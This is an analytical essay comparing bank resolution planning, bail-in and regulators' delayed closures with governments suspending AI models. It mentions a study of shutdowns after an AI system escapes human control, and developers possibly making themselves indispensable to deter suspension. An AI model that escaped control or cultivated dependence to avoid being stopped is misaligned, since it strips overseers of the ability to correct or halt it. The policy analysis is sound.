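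A supplier required to keep providing services must still be paid. The PRA expects service companies within a banking group to have ready access to cash, or assets they can quickly turn into cash, worth at least one-sixth of the yearly fixed costs of their critical services. If the sister company in the example has fixed costs of £120 million a year, it needs at least £20 million, enough for two months. The group cannot count the same money towards its other liquidity requirements. It must hold more if its own tests show that two months' costs would not be enough, perhaps because key staff would want extra pay to stay. The bank itself needs enough money to keep paying outside suppliers.

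The PRA also wants service companies to employ their own managers and pay most of their salaries, so that the people running the computers don't depend on a part of the group that may disappear. When an authority sells part of a bank, the buyer rarely has all the necessary systems on the first day, so the two sides sign a transitional service agreement under which the old group continues to run the systems for the buyer. Lawyers can't write the full agreement in advance because they don't know which part will be sold, but clear records and prices allow them to draft it quickly.

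Some of this would also work for an AI developer that had run out of money. A cloud host that had agreed to continue its service, and knew it would be paid, could keep the model running while the authorities looked for a buyer. The same contract would not have helped in June 2026, because a private agreement cannot require a company to supply what a government has forbidden.

### Debt that absorbs losses

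A bank with excellent records will still close if it cannot cover its losses. Authorities can cover those losses by writing off some of the bank's debts or turning them into shares, which is known as bail-in.

A bank with £100 billion of assets might have funded them with £70 billion of deposits, £20 billion of long-term debt and £10 billion of shareholders' money. If it loses £12 billion, the shareholders lose their whole £10 billion, and the authority writes off £2 billion of the debt to cover the rest. The bank's assets are now only just enough to meet its debts, so the authority converts another £8 billion of debt into new shares. That leaves £88 billion of assets against £70 billion of deposits, £10 billion of debt and £8 billion of share capital. The depositors have lost nothing, and the lenders whose debt was converted now own the bank.

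Bail-in helps keep services running because the same company survives, with its contracts, staff and computers in place. It works only if the bank has issued enough suitable debt beforehand. Since 2022 the FSB's standard for the largest global banks has required capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of their assets, adjusted for risk. Many countries have extended similar requirements to smaller banks. *The importance of resolution planning and loss-absorbing capacity* (FSB, 2024) names the European Union, Hong Kong and the UK as places where the requirements can apply to any bank. The Key Attributes entitle lenders to compensation if bail-in leaves them worse off than an ordinary liquidation would have.

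### A closure weekend

Bail-in keeps a bank open under new owners. Authorities more often close a smaller bank and move its business elsewhere, ideally over a weekend.

Suppose that by Thursday the invented bank is losing deposits faster than it can replace them. Under the Key Attributes, an authority should act when a bank is no longer viable, or is likely to stop being viable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. It should act before the bank's debts exceed its assets, because an early closure leaves more money to cover the losses. To do this, the authority has to rely on a prediction that could be wrong, so an official who would rather wait has a defensible reason to.

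On Friday evening, after the branches have shut, the authority takes control of the bank and removes its directors. If it has found a buyer, it transfers the deposits and the payments business that night. The shareholders, lenders and customers have no veto. If there is no buyer, the authority transfers the business to a bridge entity, in this case a temporary bank that it sets up under public control. The authority chooses the new bank's managers and decides how to fund it. It can also reverse a transfer within a limited time if it has moved the wrong things.

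The derivatives are the most urgent problem. These contracts usually allow the other side to terminate when a bank enters resolution. If thousands of traders did so at once, the bank would lose its protection against market movements, and others might have to sell assets quickly. The authority therefore imposes a stay, which temporarily stops traders from terminating their contracts. The FSB's *Temporary stay on early termination rights* suggests a limit of two business days, so a stay that began on Friday evening would last until Tuesday evening at the latest.

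The stay has conditions that protect traders. The authority must transfer all of the bank's eligible contracts with a particular trader or none of them, so it cannot transfer only the profitable ones. If the bank misses a payment during the stay, the trader can terminate at once. Traders whose contracts move to a sound new bank cannot use the old bank's failure as grounds to terminate them. Traders whose contracts are not transferred can terminate them when the stay ends.

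By Saturday, staff are using the bank's records to check which systems the wage payments need, and they are telling suppliers that the new bank will pay them. Officials are also calling their counterparts in countries where the bank has branches. On Monday the cards work and the 40,000 employers can pay their staff. The restructuring may take another year. Shareholders can still sue, but the FSB wants courts to award compensation for mistakes rather than reverse the transfer, so that customers do not have to move twice.

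The weekend gives the authority about 60 hours when most customers expect little from their bank. People use AI models at all hours, so a similar handover for AI would need to be ready before the order arrived. When the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening in June, users lost access in less than five hours, and programs that ran over the weekend failed immediately.

### Silicon Valley Bank

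Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023 after a run that was too fast for the usual resolution timetable.

| March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | Customers withdrew about $42 billion and asked for about $100 billion more the next day |
| Friday 10 | California's bank regulator closed SVB in the morning; the FDIC took over and moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank |
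| Sunday 12 | The government announced that it would protect every deposit |
| Monday 13 | The FDIC opened a bridge bank holding all the deposits |
| Sunday 26 | First Citizens Bank agreed to buy most of the business |

SVB had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC three months before it failed. Its parent company had about $210 billion of assets, below the $250 billion at which section 165(d) ordinarily requires a group to write a living will. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, guesses in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) that neither SVB nor the FDIC had planned for what followed.

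On Friday, the FDIC promised customers full access to their insured deposits by Monday morning. Those with more than the $250,000 insured limit would get part of the excess within a week and a certificate for the remainder. This broadly matched the standard's recommendation to protect small depositors and leave large ones exposed to losses. But about 94% of SVB's deposits were above the limit, and much of that money belonged to companies that needed it for wages. By Sunday, officials had decided that making those companies wait could set off runs on other banks. They used an emergency exception for systemic risk, which allowed the FDIC to protect all depositors.

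The bridge bank worked as intended. It opened on Monday with customers' money available, and the FDIC found a buyer within two weeks. According to the FDIC's account, reproduced by FR Tracker, the run left no time to offer SVB to buyers before it failed, and the bridge bank provided that time afterwards.

Sharing out the losses went much less well. SVB had too little loss-absorbing debt to protect its uninsured depositors, so the deposit insurance fund took a loss that the FDIC first estimated at about $20 billion. Other banks later covered the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits through a special charge. Customers of a bank like SVB may now expect the same protection, which would give them less reason to spread their money between banks or check whether theirs is sound, a problem known as moral hazard.

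The FDIC's inspector general found in 2024 that the agency's readiness for large regional bank failures was "not sufficiently mature". Gould uses this as evidence against the plans that the FDIC requires from banks. But he notes that the inspector general partly blamed a pause in those plans from 2018 to 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them. Those causes are at least as strong a reason to improve the planning as to reduce it.

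### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks, failed later that month, after it and its supervisors had spent more than a decade preparing for such a failure. The Swiss plan was a bail-in at the parent company, which would have wiped out the shareholders and turned bonds into new shares while the branches stayed open.

On Sunday 19 March, the Swiss government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse, its smaller rival, for 3 billion Swiss francs. The central bank provided large emergency loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, though it never had to pay. The supervisor also wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses early. Ordinary bondholders lost nothing. Shareholders received UBS shares, although in a resolution they normally lose everything before any bondholder loses anything. A Swiss court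 ruled in October 2025 that the write-off had been unlawful, and the supervisor appealed.

Karin Keller-Sutter, then the Swiss finance minister, said in an interview quoted by Gould that the authorities could legally have followed the plan, but that in practice "the economic damage would be considerable." Nobody had ever bailed in a bank of that size, and markets were already nervous after SVB. Credit Suisse was in trouble because customers no longer trusted it, even though it still met its capital requirements. A bail-in would have given it more capital, but customers might still have kept leaving. The UBS takeover gave them a bank they trusted by Monday morning.

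Opinions about the plan differ. The FSB's *2023 Resolution Report* (2023) calls that spring's failures the first real test of the framework on a larger scale and finds that they showed its strengths. The FSB reasons that Switzerland had a workable alternative but preferred a sale. It also found problems to fix, including how a bail-in would fit with foreign securities laws. Gould, by contrast, takes the minister's words as a verdict on the whole approach. Both have a stake in the answer, since the FSB wrote the standard and Gould wants to cut American planning rules.

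Having a plan may have strengthened the Swiss authorities' position in negotiations with UBS and Credit Suisse, but that is hard to show. It is clearer that the plan did not make them willing to use it. The minister weighed the damage from acting against the damage from holding back, which is the same problem the supervisor faced at the start of this account. Years of preparation had not reduced the damage from acting enough.

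The Swiss solution, selling Credit Suisse to UBS, would also be of limited use for a suspended AI model. The sale worked because customers trusted UBS more than Credit Suisse. A sale could work for a bankrupt AI developer if a rival had the money and the computers. But a model that helps people build weapons would be just as dangerous under a new owner.

### How supervisors grade living wills

Under section 165(d), a living will has to show how the group could go through "rapid and orderly resolution" in bankruptcy, which means within a reasonable time and without seriously harming the country's financial stability. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agree that a plan is not credible, the group has to fix it by a deadline. If it doesn't, the two regulators can impose stricter capital and liquidity requirements, restrict its growth and eventually force it to sell businesses.

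In April 2016 the agencies jointly failed the resolution plans of five of the eight largest American banking groups. Shearman & Sterling lists the five as Wells Fargo, JP Morgan Chase, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The plans from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also had weaknesses, but the agencies did not jointly fail either. They told Citigroup to correct some shortcomings.

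Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time. In December 2016 the agencies decided that the fifth, Wells Fargo, had not corrected two of its three deficiencies. One was in how it had organised its legal entities. The other was in its shared services, which are the computers, staff and contracts that a failing bank has to keep working. The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking businesses or buying non-bank companies, and warned that they would cap the size of its non-bank business if it missed another deadline. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it submitted a better plan. The grading therefore had some effect on an otherwise healthy bank, and it covered operational details as well as money.

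Gould, who used to help banks write these plans, thinks the process was unfair. The agencies gave feedback on the 2013 plans in August 2014, clarified it the following February and received new plans in July 2015. They then failed more than half of the large banks for not meeting expectations that he says were never published. He also says the finished plans were too long to be much help to anyone dealing with a failing bank. Both complaints are plausible, but neither shows that the agencies were wrong about the gaps they found.

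Recent assessments of these plans have been milder. In September 2026 the agencies published letters on the plans of 15 banking groups. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies doubted whether the American Express plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in any of the 15. A customer who looked only at the formal result might have missed that doubt.

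### Do living wills work?

Only a bank's failure can show whether its living will works, and large banks seldom fail, so researchers have mostly studied what investors expect. If lenders believe the government will rescue a bank, they charge it less interest. A living will that makes a rescue less likely should therefore raise the bank's borrowing costs.

Cetorelli and Traina tested this in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018). They compared each bank that had to write a living will with a weighted mix of other banks whose funding costs had previously moved in the same way. The requirement raised affected banks' annual cost of capital by about 0.22 percentage points, or about $220 million a year for a bank with $100 billion of funding. The effect was larger for banks whose failure would do more damage. Deposit costs did not noticeably change, as one would expect if insured depositors had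 never worried about a failure.

This is good evidence that investors took the threat of losses more seriously, but we can learn little from it about whether payments would continue during a closure. It also predates 2023, when large depositors in the US and most bondholders in Switzerland took no losses, so investors may have changed their views since.

The FSB reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence in its 2021 evaluation of the reforms for banks considered too big to fail. It found that large banks had become safer and easier to resolve, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Large banks' funding advantage had shrunk but not disappeared, and governments still supported some failing banks. Because the evaluation covered higher capital requirements as well as resolution planning, the FSB could not isolate how much of the improvement came from the plans.

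Planning also takes time and money. Both regulators and banks told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that living wills had raised their costs. Gould cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolving failed American banks cost at least $45 billion more than it should have over 15 years, with $41 billion of that due to new inefficiencies in the process. Gould worries that planning contributed, but he does not show that it did. Those years began with the worst banking crisis since the 1930s, and most of the banks that failed were far too small to have written a plan.

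### What American rules require now

The FDIC has a separate planning rule for individual banks, which is the one that applied to SVB. It expanded this rule after the 2023 failures, began cutting it back in April 2025, and proposed a much larger reduction on 25 June 2026. According to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026), banks with $50 billion to $100 billion of assets would no longer have to file. The reduced rule would still have covered SVB and Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB with about $110 billion of assets.

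ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the remaining banks would file every three years and leave out more than half of what they must now include. The FDIC has waived the filings due in October 2026, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026). The largest groups must still file the living wills required by section 165(d), because only Congress can abolish them. Gould would like those filed only once every five to ten years.

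The proposal changes the purpose of the bank plans as well as their length. *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants fast access to operational data instead of long narratives written by banks. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) similarly describes a move away from strategy and towards the information the FDIC would need when a bank fails. This fits what happened in 2023, when the authorities abandoned their strategies within days but still had to find out quickly how the bank worked. Anyone designing a continuity plan for an AI developer would probably do well to start with the same kind of operational records.

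The FDIC would also abolish the public part of the plans. A business that keeps its payroll account at a large regional bank would have even less information about how a closure would affect it.

In November the FDIC proposed to end another requirement, that banks with two million or more deposit accounts be able to calculate within 24 hours of failing how much of each customer's money is insured. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains that the FDIC would do the calculation with its own systems. This makes sense if those systems are good enough, since a failing bank may not be able to run the calculation reliably. But the FDIC would still depend on the bank's records of who owns each account. If those records are wrong when the bank closes on a Friday night, customers will not be paid by Monday, however good the FDIC's systems are.

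## Does dependence make supervisors hesitate?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a supervisor is leaving a risky model running for good reasons or out of fear of complaints. Simple arithmetic helps to distinguish the two. Economists have also spent decades studying why bank regulators close failing banks late. In a few other fields, officials have said openly that they held back to protect people who relied on a firm.

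### The arithmetic of stopping a model

Let *H* be the expected harm from leaving a model running, *D* the cost of stopping it when nobody has prepared, and *c* the share of that cost that preparation removes. A supervisor who cares only about these quantities stops the model when

*H* > (1 − *c*)*D*

Suppose *H* is $4 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens as users first prepare for a suspension and then, feeling safer, build more on the model.

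| Situation | *D* | *c* | Cost of stopping | Does the supervisor act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Good fallbacks | 10 | 0.7 | 3 | Yes |
| Good fallbacks, more dependence | 15 | 0.7 | 4.5 | No |

The last row is a case of moral hazard, but the preparation has still helped. Stopping now causes a loss of 4.5 instead of 10, so the supervisor would act to prevent a harm of 5, which it would have tolerated at the start. *D* would have to pass 33 before stopping caused as much loss as it did without fallbacks.

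A stop is justified only if preparation removes more than 1 − *H*/*D* of *D*. With *H* at 4, that threshold is 60% when *D* is 10, 73% when *D* is 15 and 90% when *D* is 40. The last part of *D* is probably the hardest to remove, because it falls on users who have no good substitute.

More dependence doesn't have to make a supervisor hesitate if the danger grows with it. If *H* had risen from 4 to 6 while *D* rose from 10 to 15, the supervisor would have acted in the last row too.

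Real officials have to guess all three numbers, and the decision also affects them personally. The public notices when a hospital stops working but rarely when an attack is prevented. An official who expects to be blamed for the hospital and to get no credit for preventing the attack will want *H* to exceed the harm from stopping by a wide margin before suspending the models.

There can also be a respectable case for waiting. Shapiro and Skeie (2012), in *Information Management by Bank Regulators*, describe a regulator who knows that a bank is weak. If the regulator closes it today, its assets are worth 1. If the bank stays open, they will be worth a larger amount *G* with probability *q* and a smaller amount *B* otherwise. A failure costs society *C*, whether it comes now or later. Closing the bank incurs *C* for certain, while waiting incurs it only if things go badly, so the regulator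 waits when

*qG* + (1 − *q*)*B* − (1 − *q*)*C* > 1 − *C*

If *q* = 0.6, *G* = 1.2 and *B* = 0.5, the open bank's assets are worth 0.92 on average, so a regulator who could close it without disruption would do so. Once *C* exceeds about 0.13, waiting becomes the better choice, even though the bank is no healthier. Waiting works only while depositors do not know how weak the bank is, because otherwise they would run, so a regulator who waits also has a reason to keep quiet about the bank's weakness.

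*Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that a regulator should tolerate problem banks if a collapse in the value of their borrowers' collateral is sufficiently unlikely, and otherwise close them promptly. An AI supervisor deciding whether to wait would need a similar estimate of how likely a disaster is, but would have much less history to base it on.

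### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois was a Chicago bank with about $40 billion of assets. Its weaknesses became obvious in July 1982 after the failure of Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that had sold it many bad loans. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* draws on the journalist William Greider's account of what the regulators did next. Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, advised Continental's directors to change its management and lending policy. The directors refused. William Isaac, then head of the FDIC, recalled them warning that the changes would be the end of the bank and that the regulators would be to blame. Isaac said it took "real gumption" for a regulator to accept that responsibility with one of the world's biggest banks, when "no one knows what will happen". The regulators took no formal action to force out the managers or stop the dividend.

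This is unusually direct evidence of hesitation, since one of the regulators described it himself. He talked about blame and uncertainty as much as any measured harm from disruption. But C. T. Conover, who supervised national banks, told Congress that Continental's managers had seemed capable, and that after mid-1982 regulators could have done nothing more to speed its recovery. Fear of disruption explains even less of the leniency before 1982. Charles Partee, a Federal Reserve governor, said that getting tough with banks that were growing fast and making good money was "just not going to be acceptable".

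The run on Continental came in May 1984. Deposit insurance covered only 15% of its deposits, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, so large depositors had good reason to withdraw their money. Within days the regulators had arranged $2 billion of new capital and promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, including those above the $100,000 insurance limit. They then spent two months looking for a buyer but found none. In July the FDIC took over $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital and ended up with 80% of the company. Top management and the board lost their jobs, and the shareholders lost nearly everything. The FDIC's history therefore calls the bank "too big to liquidate" rather than the more famous "too big to fail".

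Regulators had ruled out liquidation mainly because almost 2,300 other banks had money in Continental. By the FDIC's count, 66 of them had more than their entire equity there, and another 113 had between half and all of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that these figures overstated the danger because they left out the insured part of each deposit and the money that would eventually be recovered from Continental's assets. Isaac replied that he had never expected all of these banks to fail. But he thought the small banks would probably have lost more than $1 billion, enough to make some of them fail, and a liquidation would have frozen their money for a long time.

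An AI supervisor could easily make the mistake that the House staff described. A list of everyone who uses a model shows who a suspension would affect, but many of those users would lose only an afternoon's work. The supervisor needs to know how much users would still lose after switching to something else, and few developers or supervisors are likely to have that figure ready when they need it.

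### Why regulators close banks late

A regulator may want banks to believe that it will close them promptly, because the threat keeps them careful. But when the time comes to close a bank, the regulator may find that closure costs too much. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) examines which closure policies a regulator would actually carry out, since banks can tell when carrying out a threat is not in the regulator's interest.

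Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer extended the argument to many banks failing at once, under the name "too many to fail". According to Kasa and Spiegel's summary in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, selling a failed bank to a healthy one usually costs a regulator less than liquidating it. As more banks fail, fewer buyers remain, so each closure becomes more expensive. Banks that expect to be rescued together then have a reason to take the same risks. An AI supervisor would face a similar problem if the same flaw turned up in several developers' models, because each developer's customers would be looking to the others for a fallback.

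Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?*, tested whether governments in 21 emerging economies were slower to act against a weak bank when the country's other banks were weak too. They followed the ten largest banks in each country from 1994 to 2000 and focused on the 164 that were privately owned for at least part of that time. Governments took over or closed 40 of these, and other institutions bought 32. They treated the purchases as a separate outcome so that they would not mistake a timely sale for a regulator's inaction.

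Governments intervened in a bank at a rate about 15% to 40% higher when the health of the other banks was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. The result held after controlling for the bank's own condition, its size, the state of the economy and banking crises. The effect was stronger for larger banks.

The reasons for the delay are less clear. Brown and Dinç found no evidence that governments waited longer with banks that had borrowed heavily from other banks, as they should have if they feared that one failure would cause others. However, the yearly figures could have missed overnight loans. They did find more delay in countries with large budget deficits. In 34 of the 40 cases, the government kept the bank operating after taking it over, so customers would usually have kept their service. This suggests that governments delayed more to put off spending than to protect users.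 That motive would probably be weak when a supervisor orders a developer to suspend a model, because a suspension costs the state little directly. It would be stronger for a seizure, after which the state might have to pay to run the model itself.

Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, used American regulators' decisions about closing banks to infer which costs the regulators were trying to avoid. They attributed delays to a wish to defer costs, political influence, and a reluctance to close the largest and smallest troubled banks. Fear of wide economic disruption could explain the reluctance to close the largest banks, but probably not the smallest. According to *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), a University of Texas account of the work, these patterns appeared in 1986–1992 and had gone by 2008–2012. Wardlaw credits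 reforms by the regulators. The change is encouraging, although government capital in 2008 may have kept some of the largest banks from reaching the point where regulators had to decide whether to close them.

Kasa and Spiegel argue that regulators may close fewer banks in bad times because they judge each bank against its peers, not because they hesitate. When every bank is doing badly, the likely cause is bad luck, so a regulator who wants to punish carelessness should close the banks that are doing worse than the others. In data on more than 12,000 American banks from 1992 to 1997, a bank's own ratio of assets to liabilities and the average ratio in its home state both helped predict closure, as this rule implies. Anthropic made a partly similar argument in its defence in June 2026, when it said that other developers' models could do what Fable 5 had done. That comparison matters to a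 supervisor worried about attackers for a different reason, which is that stopping one model prevents little harm if attackers can use a rival's model instead.

Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list other reasons for delay that earlier research has proposed, including supervisors' wish to hide their past mistakes, fear of starting a panic, elections, and a shortage of staff. A late closure alone is therefore weak evidence of dependence.

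Delay can also make the eventual damage worse. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators left many insolvent lenders open. To separate the effect of leniency from the local conditions that might have caused it, the study uses differences in where a particular type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s. States with more leniency initially had more lending and property activity, so waiting would have seemed to work in the first few years. After the leniency ended in 1989, those states had larger falls in property, credit and output. The study's estimates imply that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–91.

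### Medicines from banned factories

The US Food and Drug Administration can ban a foreign factory from sending medicines to the United States. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that since 2013 the agency had exempted some products made at more than 20 banned factories, nearly all in India. The exemptions covered at least 150 drugs or their ingredients.

One of the factories belonged to Sun Pharma. Inspectors who arrived unannounced in 2022 found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, and records of "blackish" vials that had gone to the United States. The FDA banned the factory but let it keep shipping more than a dozen drugs. In 2023 it banned two factories owned by another company, Intas, and granted more than 50 exemptions at the same time. ProPublica reports that a later inspection of the Sun factory again found dirty equipment and impurities, and that the FDA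 kept both the ban and the remaining exemptions.

This case connects dependence to leniency more clearly than the others here. The FDA said it granted exemptions to prevent shortages, and it removed them when it no longer feared a shortage. Conditions at the factory were the same on the day the FDA withdrew an exemption as on the day before, so the natural explanation is that patients' need for the drug had changed.

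It is harder to say whether the FDA was wrong. Going without a cancer or epilepsy drug can be worse than taking one from a bad factory, and the agency required extra quality checks before shipment. A former official involved in the exemptions thought the odds of an unsafe drug were tiny. But the checks depended partly on companies that inspectors had caught manipulating or destroying records, and the FDA did not routinely test the drugs itself. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. The complaints mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused any of them. Without systematic testing, the FDA could not know how large *H* was, so it could not soundly compare it with the harm from the shortage.

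The agency also told the public very little. It first mentioned these exemptions to Congress in 2024, in a footnote to a report. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug division for many years, said the information would have caused "some kind of frenzy". The regulator in Shapiro and Skeie's paper keeps quiet for much the same reason.

The FDA had helped to create the dependence. Since the late 2000s it had given Sun more than 250 approvals for generic drugs while the company's violations accumulated. Woodcock said the agency feared lawsuits if it refused applications because of a company's record. Peter Baker, a former inspector, told ProPublica, "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." A supervisor that can limit how widely a doubtful model spreads faces an easier decision early on than it will later.

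### KPMG after Arthur Andersen

In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The conviction barred Andersen from auditing public companies, and the firm collapsed. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2005, too late to help those employees.

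Three months later KPMG, another large accounting firm, admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters to wealthy clients. The Justice Department filed a criminal charge but agreed to drop it if the firm paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and kept to the agreement. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy.

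Andersen's collapse had left four large accounting firms, and a conviction of KPMG might have left three. Punishing Andersen had therefore made it more damaging to punish KPMG. The same could happen in AI, because customers who leave a banned developer will move to the few that remain.

Prosecutors had other reasons to settle. KPMG had confessed, and prosecutors could still charge the people responsible, which they did. They gave up only the penalty that threatened the firm's existence, and the fine and the monitor were serious measures. A settlement with a monitor would have been much harder to defend if KPMG's tax advice had been an immediate danger to life.

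### One government at two speeds

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but he gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. The Pentagon, whose exclusion of Anthropic survived a court challenge, needed about two months more. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic almost no time to stop serving Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

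These two decisions are the closest comparison available in AI so far, because the same administration acted against the same developer in the same year. As the threshold rule predicts, it moved slowly when its own departments depended on the models and quickly when customers had had them for only three days.

But the cases differ in other ways. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about limits on military use, and a department that expected Claude to do immediate harm is unlikely to have kept it in classified systems for another eight months. In June, officials feared that attackers would use the model. A government may also be more careful when its own work is at stake. It bore the disruption itself when it gave up Claude, whereas in June most of the disruption fell on private customers.

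A phase-out also makes stopping less disruptive, because departments can move more of their work each month. It would be unfair to call it hesitation unless the danger was urgent, in which case six months was far too long.

Low dependence cannot fully explain the speed in June either. Some officials had wanted controls before the release, and relations with the company were already bad. The directive covered only foreign nationals, so officials may not have expected it to cut off every customer. Wingrove and Metz add that Anthropic was most recently valued at more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public. This did not protect the company, but a high market value is evidently not the same as having users who cannot do without a product.

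The way officials restored access gives a further hint. They first allowed access to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the public model stayed off. These users had a strong claim to need the model, but they were also the easiest to trust, so officials may have chosen them for either reason. An order against a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would be much better evidence of whether dependence makes supervisors hesitate.

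### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, its popular older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmer manner or had become attached to it. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back.

OpenAI brought back the old model in response to paying customers, as most companies would, and doing so cost it relatively little. No supervisor was involved, and nobody had ordered the withdrawal on grounds of danger. Still, the episode suggests that users may react angrily to a suspension. The people who complained had access to a newer model from the same company, which did better on most tests. A supervisor who counted only lost working hours would have put *D* close to zero and would have been surprised by the anger.

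The attachment also makes harm harder to weigh. Warmth and agreeableness make a chatbot hard to give up, and they are also why critics worry about vulnerable people relying on such chatbots. In these cases, the same traits raise both *H* and *D*.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some people protested this time too, but the six-month delay had given most users time to switch to other models.

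### Do developers want to be indispensable?

A developer that expects supervisors to hesitate has a reason to make itself hard to stop. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes, because the impression makes it harder for politicians to withdraw their support for AI and reassures investors and partners who might otherwise worry about the company's enormous commitments. Leicht points to OpenAI's many deals with other companies and foreign governments, each of which gives another party an interest in OpenAI's survival.

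The issue became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, mentioned a federal "backstop" in an interview. White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted a government backstop. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, he wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", and added that other companies would go on serving customers.

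Analysts disagree about how much would survive such a failure. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the web of deals around OpenAI could freeze. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, expected losses to spread through chip orders and the loans that depend on them, but he did not think the government would step in. Leicht also doubts a rescue, because OpenAI employs few people, mostly in a state that does not decide elections, and because AI is unpopular. Other companies could also reuse its data centres.

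Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes the possibility more seriously. If an industry is critical to the economy or to national security, a government cannot credibly promise to let it fail, and companies that expect help will take less care. That help could be a bailout, favourable contracts, or emergency services that the company does not pay for. But Trout notes that a disaster may bring a regulatory backlash instead, as it did for American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A developer that counted on being indispensable could face public demands to close after such an accident.

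Most of this debate is about financial dependence, which makes a government reluctant to let a company go bankrupt because its investors and chip suppliers could lose money. A supervisor deciding on a suspension has to think about the people using the model that day. A rival could rent a bankrupt developer's data centres within months and leave the economy little worse off, but that would not help a hospital whose referral tool had stopped that morning. Altman's remark about other companies serving customers amounts to a claim that *c* is high. This would be true for one failed developer if the others had spare capacity, but doubtful if users had never tested a switch.

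Leicht shows that OpenAI has an incentive to seem indispensable. There is no good evidence that any developer has built up dependence in order to deter a suspension, but a company that simply sells a useful product to as many people as possible will create the same dependence.

### Does preparation make supervisors bolder?

If supervisors hesitate to stop a model because services depend on it, making a stop less harmful should make them more willing to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this argument for the most extreme cases, in which an AI system has escaped human control and authorities may have to shut down data centres, networks or even power supplies. He proposes that the threshold for using each measure should roughly match the damage it would do. Leaders who know that food, medicine and government will survive a shutdown are then more likely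 to order one in time. He adds that the threat of a shutdown would deter a hostile AI system more if people could carry it out without severe harm to themselves. The reasoning is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it, and an ordinary suspension is a far smaller decision than the shutdowns he considers.

Banking gives some support to the idea that supervisors hesitate less when they can keep services running. In 1987, three years after the rescue of Continental Illinois, Congress let the FDIC set up bridge banks, which keep a failed bank operating temporarily. In 1991 it required the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19% of bank failures and rescues from 1986 to 1991, and in 62% from 1992 to 1994. Bridge banks can't explain the whole increase, since the 1991 law restricted the FDIC's discretion directly.

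The bank failures of 2023 suggest that a plan on paper may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, American officials had the power to set up a bridge bank but still chose to protect every depositor, and the Swiss authorities did not use their plan for Credit Suisse. The threshold rule depends on the *c* that officials believe in when they decide, and they have little reason to trust a fallback that nobody has tried.

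The FDA's exemptions come closer to a direct test. When the agency stopped fearing a shortage of a drug, it extended the ban to that drug. Intas said that it never shipped some of its exempted drugs because the FDA had found other suppliers. As the threshold rule predicts, once there was a working substitute, the regulator enforced an order that it had been unwilling to enforce in full. But the process has been slow, and two and a half years after the ban on the Sun factory, five of its drugs still had exemptions.

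## When can a suspended model safely go on serving anyone?

Authorities that resolve a failed bank assume its everyday services are harmless. A bank that fails because it made bad loans can still process wage payments without hurting anyone, so an authority can wipe out the shareholders and keep the payments going. Money laundering is an exception, because the payments do the damage. With AI, the service itself may be the reason for the suspension. If a model is helping people break into computers, a bridge entity that kept it running would help them too.

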